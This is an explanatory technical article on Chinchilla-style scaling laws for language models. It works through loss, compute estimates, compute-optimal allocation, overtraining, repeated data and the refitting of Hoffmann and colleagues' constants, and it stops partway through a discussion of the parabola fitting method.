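# Chinchilla-style scaling laws and when reusing a pretrained model beats training from scratch

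## Loss, parameters, tokens, compute, and two ways to reuse a model

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts how good a model will be from a few numbers, chiefly the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and it is called Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. The usual law describes a model that starts from random numbers. But training a large model is expensive, so a developer who already has a trained one would often rather build on it than start again. This sometimes saves a great deal of computation and sometimes saves none, and the same kind of formula can help tell which case applies.

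### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks, and the fixed list of them is called the vocabulary. Apertus, a family of models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released in 2025, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put 4,096 tokens at about 3,000 words. The developers published the weights, the data and the training recipe, so Apertus is convenient for example calculations.

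During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model so that this token would have been a little more probable. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the predictions are going. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed, take the negative natural logarithm, and average. With some invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token:

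| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average is 2.84 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). If further training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the last entry would fall by 0.69 and the average would fall to 2.61. A model that gave every token in Apertus's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.8, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Many authors report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.84 is a perplexity of about 17, as if the model were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens each time.

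The loss L in a scaling law is this average on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same vocabulary. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that a larger vocabulary tends to raise the average. Their training curves also jump wherever they switched to a different mixture of data, because some text is easier to predict.

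AI companies now argue about loss in public. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a common yardstick for developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He adds that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A model that reaches the same loss with less compute is therefore equally good at prediction. It usually has similar ability at real tasks, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss and ability still correlate, but loss does not measure that ability.

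### Parameters, and why training costs about 6ND

A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it, and N is the number of parameters. Most of them are in layers, blocks of computation that run one after another. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token and passes on a new list of the same length, called the model's width. Apertus 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Based on its published dimensions, each layer has about 0.86 billion parameters, for a total of 68.5 billion across the layers. Another 2.1 billion are in the embeddings, two large tables that translate between the vocabulary and the lists of numbers inside the model. Copying layers adds parameters to the layers but not to the embeddings, so comparisons of model size before and after growth usually exclude embeddings.

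D is the number of training tokens, which is 15 trillion for Apertus 70B. Training compute C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out the count for a single layer. On the way forward, the computer uses two operations per parameter, multiplying the parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running sum. Working backward from the error, it uses two more to find how the error depends on the numbers that flowed into the layer, and another two to find how the error depends on the parameter itself.

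For Apertus 70B, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed count is about 7% higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴. Nearly all of the gap is attention, the part of each layer that compares tokens with one another. These comparisons involve no parameters, so a rule based on N omits them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, left attention out because it typically took under 10% of the total. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) instead counts the operations part by part. An error of this size hardly matters if reuse halves the compute, but it would matter a good deal for a claimed saving of 5%.

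The rule also implies that processing a token takes half as much compute on a model with half the parameters. A developer could therefore save compute by doing the early part of training on a small model, if there is a way to carry the result over to a large one.

Apertus is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its layers' parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies that N in 6ND counts only these. Trinity Large, whose compute *ÜberWeb* (2026) tabulates, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the figure for Apertus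 70B, although Trinity Large has nearly six times as many parameters. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

### Power laws with a floor

More parameters or more tokens lower the loss, by less and less each time. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, write the usual shape for one variable X, which can be either N or D, as

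L = A·X^(−α) + E

E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. More data or a larger model can reduce the remaining term, A·X^(−α), and the exponent α controls how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose, to take easy numbers, that E is 2, A is 1, α is 0.3, and X counts billions of training tokens. At one billion tokens the loss is 3. Every tenfold increase in tokens then roughly halves the distance to the floor: the loss is 2.5 at 10 billion, 2.25 at 100 billion, and about 2.13 at a trillion. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the formula into

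log(L − E) = log A − α·log X

which is a straight line with slope −α. On axes where each step means "ten times more", the cheap runs at 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens line up, and it is very natural to lay a ruler along them and read off what a trillion tokens would give. This is the main practical use of scaling laws. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe it, a researcher fits the law to many small runs and forecasts the loss of a much larger one before committing the compute to it. The models in their own study had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters.

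Only L − E follows the straight line, and nobody can observe E. Fitting a line to the raw losses at 10 and 100 billion tokens, without accounting for this floor, would predict a loss of 2.03 at a trillion tokens, which is close, and 1.82 at ten trillion, which is impossible because it is below the floor. There would be little sign of this error in the small runs.

An extrapolation also assumes that everything else stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published for its successive models, all measured on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The break does not refute any scaling law, because this is a trend over calendar time, and a company can change its data, methods and spending all at once. But it shows that extrapolating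 a trend can give badly wrong predictions when the conditions behind it change.

The joint loss law adds two of these power laws, one in N and one in D, to a single floor, E: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

### Checkpoints and learning-rate schedules

Reuse starts from a checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. The timing of the save matters because of the learning rate.

Training changes the parameters in many small steps, and the learning rate sets how large the steps are. Developers vary it over the run according to a schedule. In the cosine schedule, the older standard, the rate climbs briefly to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve until the last step. The whole curve depends on the length of the run, so the developer has to fix that length in advance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines the warmup-stable-decay schedule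 as a linear rise to the peak, a long stretch at a constant rate, and a final reduction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the emerging standard for pretraining and gives typical lengths of 1–5% of the run for the warmup and 10–20% for the decay. Apertus 70B followed this pattern, with a learning rate that rose over the first 16.8 billion tokens, stayed constant until 13.5 trillion, and then fell to a tenth of its peak. The team had first planned for 9 trillion tokens and was able to train for longer without changing the schedule.

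The decay, or cooldown, can lower the loss a surprising amount. Large steps make the parameters keep overshooting, and smaller steps let them settle. In *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on small language models, a run that stopped at the end of the stable phase had a training loss of 3.188, while one that spent its last 20% on decay reached 3.125, the same as a cosine schedule. The size of that gap is only a rough guide, because a run with a 10% decay ended at 3.234, worse than no decay at all. Apertus 70B's loss curve, by contrast, barely bent when the cooldown began, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the peak learning rate had been too low from the start.

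One run therefore provides two different starting points for reuse. A checkpoint from after the decay has a lower loss and is the better finished model, but to train it further at full speed the developer must raise the learning rate again, which undoes part of the improvement from the decay. A checkpoint from the stable phase has a higher loss, but the developer can continue training it without raising the learning rate.

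The same property reduces the compute needed for scaling experiments. A researcher can do one long stable run, branch off a short decay at several points, and treat each branch as a complete shorter run. Liew and Kato chose the schedule partly for this reason in their study of more than 450 runs.

### Continued pretraining and model growth

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on a large amount of data, usually of a new kind, without changing the model's size. Liew and Kato distinguish it by scale from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Continued pretraining typically uses billions of tokens, while instruction tuning uses millions or fewer. The first-stage tokens, D1, are those used to train the base model, and the second-stage tokens, D2, are those used after reuse begins.

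In a recent case, *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026), Xu, Turki and colleagues took the finished 70B model, whose D1 was 15 trillion tokens, and trained it on about 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. They trained the 8B model on about 4 trillion more. They kept the layers and width the same and only added entries to the vocabulary tables for the new image and audio tokens. By the 6ND rule, the second stage of the 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, 13% as many as the first.

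The 2025 report had listed, as one advantage of the warmup-stable-decay schedule, that the team could later continue training without raising the learning rate again. But Xu and colleagues restarted from the cooled-down checkpoints and warmed the rate back up from zero. The loss on text rose slowly through the first part of the new training and dropped back sharply only in the next cooldown. They attributed most of the rise to the re-warming, though they also tested other explanations. Returning to a lower peak rate for the 8B reduced the rise but didn't eliminate it, and mixing text with other media seemed to contribute. Weight decay (a routine pull on the parameters toward zero) was not a cause. Some of the second-stage compute therefore went to recovering a text loss that the base model had already reached.

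In model growth, the developer builds a larger model from a smaller trained one and then trains the larger model. In one experiment, Liew and Kato took a base model of 0.5 billion parameters and placed a second copy of its whole block of layers on top of the first, a method called stacking. This gave a model of 1 billion parameters, a growth factor g of 2, which they trained further on the same dataset. For comparison, they also trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch.

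The grown model had the lower loss when there were few second-stage tokens, however long its base model had trained. As second-stage tokens increased, its loss levelled off, and the model trained from scratch eventually reached a lower loss. This happened even though the comparison counted only the grown model's second-stage tokens and left out its base model's training.

No such crossing point has been recorded for Apertus 1.5. Finding one would require training a second 70B model from scratch on the same mixture, which few would pay for, so most of the evidence has to come from smaller models and formulas fitted to them. For both kinds of reuse, the question is for which D1 and D2, and up to what token count, a reused model reaches a given loss with less compute than a new model of the same size.

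## The joint loss law and the compute-optimal choice

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the joint loss law in the form that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a fault in the original fit and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The calculations below use these values unless another fit is named.

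### What the three terms mean

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, because a model of limited size could not represent every pattern in language even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. One term can cover both limits because more text and more steps are the same thing when a model reads everything once.

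For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

About 92% of the predicted loss is the irreducible floor. A developer can reduce only the remaining 0.157 nats, so differences in the second or third decimal place matter a lot.

The formula adds one term for the shortage of parameters, N, to another for the shortage of training tokens, D. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it means that doubling the tokens from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion lowers the loss by 0.017 whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion. It also means that more data can't reduce the loss caused by having too few parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and unlimited text would level off at a loss of 1.991, still above Chinchilla's 1.974. Similarly, a model of unlimited size trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens would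 stop at 1.892.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this shape. In their argument, the parameter term measures how well the best possible model of a given size can do. The data term measures how far training falls short of that model, and this gap should shrink with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on N. But the theorems they drew on cover simpler cases, such as two-layer networks, and suggest exponents of about a half, while the fitted exponents are closer to a third. The formula is therefore supported mostly by its fit to training runs, and it doesn't fit all of them. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than the formula could explain. The formula also has no term for a second training stage, where the first-stage tokens might change how much the second-stage tokens reduce the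 loss.

### Splitting a compute budget

With a fixed compute budget C, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which must be C/(6N). Putting that into the law leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

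−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N, and writing D again for C/(6N), gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

One percent more parameters takes as much extra compute as one percent more tokens, so at the best split the two must lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, the developer could reach a lower loss with the same compute by moving some of it from one to the other.

To solve for N, replace D with C/(6N) once more and collect the powers of N on one side:

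N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

Taking the root gives N_opt, and dividing C/6 by N_opt gives D_opt:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent for N has β, the exponent of the data term, in its numerator because when β is large, a modest increase in tokens is enough to shrink the data term, and most of any new compute can go to parameters.

With the refitted values, G is 0.120 and the two exponents are 0.513 and 0.487. Chinchilla's training took 5.88 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule. For that budget, the formulas give 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was actually trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the predicted losses for the two allocations differ by only 0.00002.

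Since the exponents are nearly equal, ten times as much compute calls for about 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as many tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore barely changes, which is the basis for the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rule depends on how parameters are counted. The published sizes of Hoffmann's models differ by up to 15% from sizes calculated from their dimensions, yet the optimum stayed near 20 under all three counting methods they tried. Errors that affect small models more than large ones, such as including or leaving out the embeddings, could matter more because they can make the best ratio change with compute.

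The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the dataset and training method. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, got about 25 with different data and a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates).

The loss also changes little around the optimum. With Chinchilla's compute, the law gives a loss of 1.979 for a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens (80 tokens per parameter), only 0.005 above the minimum. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in experiments that models trained on 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all lay close to the best achievable loss for their compute.

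A flat valley in loss is less flat in compute, though. Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the law shows how the reducible loss falls when a developer always chooses the best split:

L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), here C^(−0.178)

Ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above the irreducible loss, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The 35-billion-parameter model's loss is only 0.005 above the best achievable with its compute, yet the model uses about 21% more compute than that loss requires. Lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.01 would take about 45% more compute. Likewise, when reusing a pretrained model, a saving that looks large in compute may correspond to a loss difference of only a few thousandths of a nat.

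### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each one, taking the size with the lowest loss as N_opt. Third, they fitted the joint loss law. All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate.

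This contradicted the advice that developers had been following. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. The earlier study had used one schedule length for every model and read off losses partway through training. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of a short run that had completed its own schedule, and training on less text looked less useful than it was. In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, outperformed one with 4.74 billion, close to the size the earlier study recommended.

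The larger test was Chinchilla itself. DeepMind had trained its earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one token per parameter. It trained Chinchilla with about the same compute, but made the model a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

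The refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher. Its limited parameter count adds 0.05 to the floor, and its limited training data adds 0.13. A model that split compute optimally between parameters and data could have reached the same loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

Chinchilla's win is good evidence that the advice points in the right direction, but a poor measure of the size of the effect. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different vocabulary and a more precise stored copy of its weights. In a small comparison with 680 million parameters, the changes to the optimizer and the stored weights lowered the loss on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla might have been trained on more of the test passages because its training set was larger, so they put more weight on the question-answering results. There were only two runs at this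 scale, with none in between.

### Overtraining a small model

The compute-optimal choice minimizes loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is not optimal in any other sense. A developer who will run the model for millions of users also has to pay for every token it processes or generates, and that cost grows with N. It can then make sense to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule suggests.

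We can use the law to calculate how much extra compute this takes. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model trained on increasing numbers of tokens. Each row also gives the least compute that would reach the same loss, and the model size that would reach it with that compute.

| Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Training compute | Least compute for that loss | Model size at least compute | Cost of overtraining |
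|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 20 | 2.157 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 8 billion | 1.0 times |
| 640 billion | 80 | 2.091 | 3.1 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | 15 billion | 1.2 times |
| 2.56 trillion | 320 | 2.051 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²² | 23 billion | 2.0 times |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.022 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 34 billion | 5.5 times |

Moderate overtraining wastes little compute, about a sixth at four times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. The waste then grows steeply, because the data term has become small and the parameter term stays at 0.173. The model in the last row uses more training compute than Chinchilla and still ends with a higher loss.

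That row has the size and token count of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The losses are the law's predictions for Chinchilla's data and methods, so they don't measure Llama's real loss. The alternative with 34 billion parameters would need less than a fifth of the training compute, but more than four times as much compute for each token it processes after training. At two operations per parameter, the smaller model saves 5.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, which would offset its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. With less use than that, the larger model would need less compute overall.

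*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this reasoning to systems that generate many answers to each question. Generating more answers multiplies the compute needed to run the model, so a budget that covers both training and use favors small, overtrained models even more. Google's Gemma 7B was trained on about 860 tokens per parameter, Llama 2 7B on about 290, and Apertus 70B on about 214 (15 trillion tokens in total). A developer who reuses a published model will therefore usually start from one already well past the compute-optimal point.

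It was not obvious that a law fitted near 20 tokens per parameter would hold so far out, and Gadre and colleagues tested this directly. They assumed that α and β are equal and wrote M for the ratio D/N. Up to notation, the law then becomes

L = E + (A·M^(α/2) + B·M^(−α/2))·(C/6)^(−α/2)

For any fixed M, the reducible loss is a power law in compute with exponent α/2. M changes only the factor in front, so models with different ratios should lie on parallel lines on logarithmic axes. The experiments showed this for ratios between 20 and 640.

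They then fitted the formula to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. This run used 640 tokens per parameter and 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The prediction was off by 0.7%. At 5 tokens per parameter, losses deviated from the trend and the law became unreliable.

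An error of 0.7% is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but on a loss of 2 it amounts to 0.014 nats, and at Chinchilla's scale an improvement of that size would take about 70% more compute. The law is accurate enough to plan an overtrained run, but not to settle by itself whether a method of reuse saves 20% of the compute. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,900 tokens per parameter is also well outside the range that Gadre and colleagues tested.

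### When tokens repeat

This analysis assumes that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues kept their scaling runs below one pass over the data, although they trained Chinchilla on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 passes over its main web collection. Developers now repeat data more often because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. Repetition also matters for reuse, since a developer who trains a base model further may well use text from its original training data.

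Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes, or epochs, so that D = RU. One way to adapt the law is to count each repeated token as a fraction η of a new one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η·(D − U))^β

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a law of this kind in 2023, in which η falls as the passes add up and repetition can never yield more useful data than a fixed multiple of U. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let that multiple vary. In their fits it is smaller for larger models, and also when there is more unique data per parameter. The common rule of thumb that four epochs are nearly as good as new data would then hold only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter. This is an extrapolation, because their own models had at most 600 million parameters.

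If η can't go below zero, a discount on repeated tokens doesn't account for the harm that repetition can do. A model that sees the same text many times can overfit, meaning that it begins to memorize that text and gets worse at predicting other text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same data ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

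Lovelace and colleagues instead leave the data term alone and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest of their three versions is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. It vanishes when R is 1, which gives back the ordinary law. For a model with 500 million parameters and 400 million unique tokens, we can calculate the effect of repetition using the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their own runs, with P at 0.023. Compared with one pass, four passes lower the predicted loss by 0.38 and eight lower it by 0.41, but sixteen lower it by only 0.29. More passes keep reducing the data term, but between eight and sixteen the penalty grows by more than the data term falls.

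This version explained 95% of the variation in loss among their repeated runs, against 58% for the discounting law. It also leads to a different choice of model size and number of epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, treating repeats as new data leads to a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs, while a more elaborate version of the penalty leads to 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model did clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4.

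The size of the penalty depends on the training settings, so a law fitted to repeated data under fixed settings partly reflects those settings. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times its usual strength, P fell by about 70%, but the loss on data seen only once rose. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that the penalty form generally fits best, but that it also makes the strange prediction that the best achievable loss rises with compute past a certain budget. They attributed this to recipes that keep the same settings at every scale. With 100 million unique tokens, such a recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. Baron and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the scale of each run, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models.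 This brought the loss to 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

Chai and Xiong reduced this dependence on formulas by measuring η directly. For each model size, they trained a series of single-pass runs and used them to find how much new data would match the loss of a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs, which is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. At a fixed D/N, the number of epochs barely depended on model size, at least among models with 23 to 361 million parameters.

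Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens keep more of their value when there are more tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found the reverse. Chai and Xiong's direct measurement seems more reliable. Qin and colleagues inferred η by inverting a fitted law, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the fit becomes a large error in the amount of data. When Chai and Xiong applied the same inversion to their own runs, the trend disappeared.

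## How the law is fitted, and how fits go wrong

The calculations so far have used refitted constants because the ones DeepMind published in 2022 contained an error. According to the published law, a model should be trained on about three times as much text per parameter as DeepMind had given Chinchilla. Outside researchers found the cause in 2024. Researchers can get very different recommendations from the same training runs depending on how they fit the law.

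### Three estimation methods

Later papers call the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used Approaches 1, 2 and 3.

In the envelope method (Approach 1), Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size for four different lengths, spanning a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated each run's loss curve to get a loss for every amount of compute the run had passed through. When all the curves are plotted against compute, their lower edge, or envelope, shows the lowest loss any run reached at each budget. At 1,500 points along this envelope, they recorded the model size and number of training tokens for the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to these values. The estimated N_opt grew as C^0.50. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling, so they needed runs of several lengths to cover the whole range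 of budgets.

The parabola method (Approach 2) uses the nine fixed budgets, which range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, the final losses of the different model sizes form a valley when plotted against log N. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each valley and took the model size at its lowest point as N_opt. They then fitted a power law to the nine results and got an exponent of 0.49.

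The direct fit (Approach 3) estimates E, A, B, α and β together from the final losses of all the runs. Putting these estimates into the formula for the optimum gave an exponent of 0.46. The other two methods only locate the best split. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the direct fit also gives a loss for any combination of N and D, including those of overtrained models.

### Inside the direct fit

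Finding five constants at once is a harder problem than drawing a parabola, and Hoffmann and colleagues took several precautions. They began by writing the law in log-sum-exp form:

log L = log[exp(log E) + exp(log A − α·log N) + exp(log B − β·log D)]

This is the same joint loss law, but the optimizer now searches over log E, log A and log B, which keeps E, A and B positive.

The search also needs a score for how badly a set of constants fits. Let z be the predicted log loss minus the observed log loss for one run. The Huber loss charges

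½z² if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − ½δ) otherwise

with δ = 0.001, and the search minimizes the total over all runs. (This "loss" measures the quality of the fit and has nothing to do with predicting text.) A miss of 0.001 in log loss is about 0.1% of the loss, or 0.002 nats for a model near 2. Beyond that point the charge grows in a straight line, so a miss of 1% counts 19 times as much as a miss of 0.1%. With ordinary squared errors it would count 100 times as much, and a few odd runs could dominate the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger δ made the law follow the small runs too closely and predict held-out larger runs badly.

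The search used L-BFGS, a standard routine that moves downhill from a starting point until it stops improving. It can get stuck in a local dip, so they ran it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The points formed a grid with five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B.

Finally, they measured uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 80% of the data at random, refitted, repeated this 100 times, and reported the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For the exponent of N_opt, the ranges were 0.488 to 0.502 for the envelope method, 0.462 to 0.534 for the parabola method, and 0.454 to 0.455 for the direct fit. The last range is surprisingly narrow for a five-constant fit to a few hundred runs, and it doesn't overlap with either of the others.

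### The replication

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a figure in the original paper. The figure was a vector graphic, so the file stored the position of every point, which gave the model size and training compute. Each point's color gave its loss, accurate to about 0.01 because the color scale had only 256 shades. They recovered 245 runs and fitted the law to 240 of them.

They also found more precise versions of the published constants in comments left in the paper's source file. The last row of this table applies the formulas for N_opt and D_opt to each set of constants, at Chinchilla's compute of 5.88 × 10²³ operations.

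| | Printed in the paper | In the source file | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 | |

Besiroglu and colleagues put the original recommendation at about 70 tokens per parameter. With the source-file constants, the best ratio rises with compute because α and β are further apart than in the refit, and it passes 70 at around 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The refitted law's ratio stays near 20, in line with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

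Part of the problem was rounding. β is an exponent on a very large number, so even rounding it from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the prediction. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, which is 1.13, and raises the predicted loss by 0.04 nats. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap between the published law and the data. The log-likelihood, where higher is better, was 562 with the printed constants, 838 with the source-file constants and 880 with the refit.

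The remaining gap arose because the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the original paper's lead authors explained that they had averaged the Huber loss over the runs when they should have summed it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it divides each already tiny improvement in the loss by several hundred, which made the improvements small enough to trigger the optimizer's stopping rule.

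The same fault explains why the published interval was so narrow. In each bootstrap round the optimizer again stopped almost where it had started, so 100 different samples gave almost the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval for the exponent was about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the published one. Since an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a valid interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs, or 2,500 times their 240.

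Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the direct fit predicted smaller optimal models than the other methods did, but their explanation, though reasonable, can't account for most of the disagreement. They suggested that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, and that the Huber loss gave more weight to the large runs. That slowdown may well be real, but the refit used the same formula and the same Huber loss and agreed with the other methods.

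The refit uses only part of the original data, read from colors on a chart, and its uncertainty grows quickly outside the range of the runs. At 10²⁶ operations, it is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The diagnosis of the optimizer is better supported because a DeepMind researcher confirmed it.

### Why parabolas miss the minimum

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the parabola method can give the wrong answer even when the data contain no noise. Companies including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have used the method, and it may seem the safer choice after the replication because it needs no delicate search.

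The reason is visible in the shape of the valley. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N_opt, so that w = 0 at the best model size. The earlier condition for the optimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, lets us write the loss at a fixed budget as

L = E + K·(e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where K is the common value of the two sides at the optimum. If α and β are equal, the two sides of the valley mirror each other. If α is larger, the loss climbs more steeply toward small models than toward large ones. A parabola is always symmetric, so the best-fitting one has its lowest point slightly off to one side.

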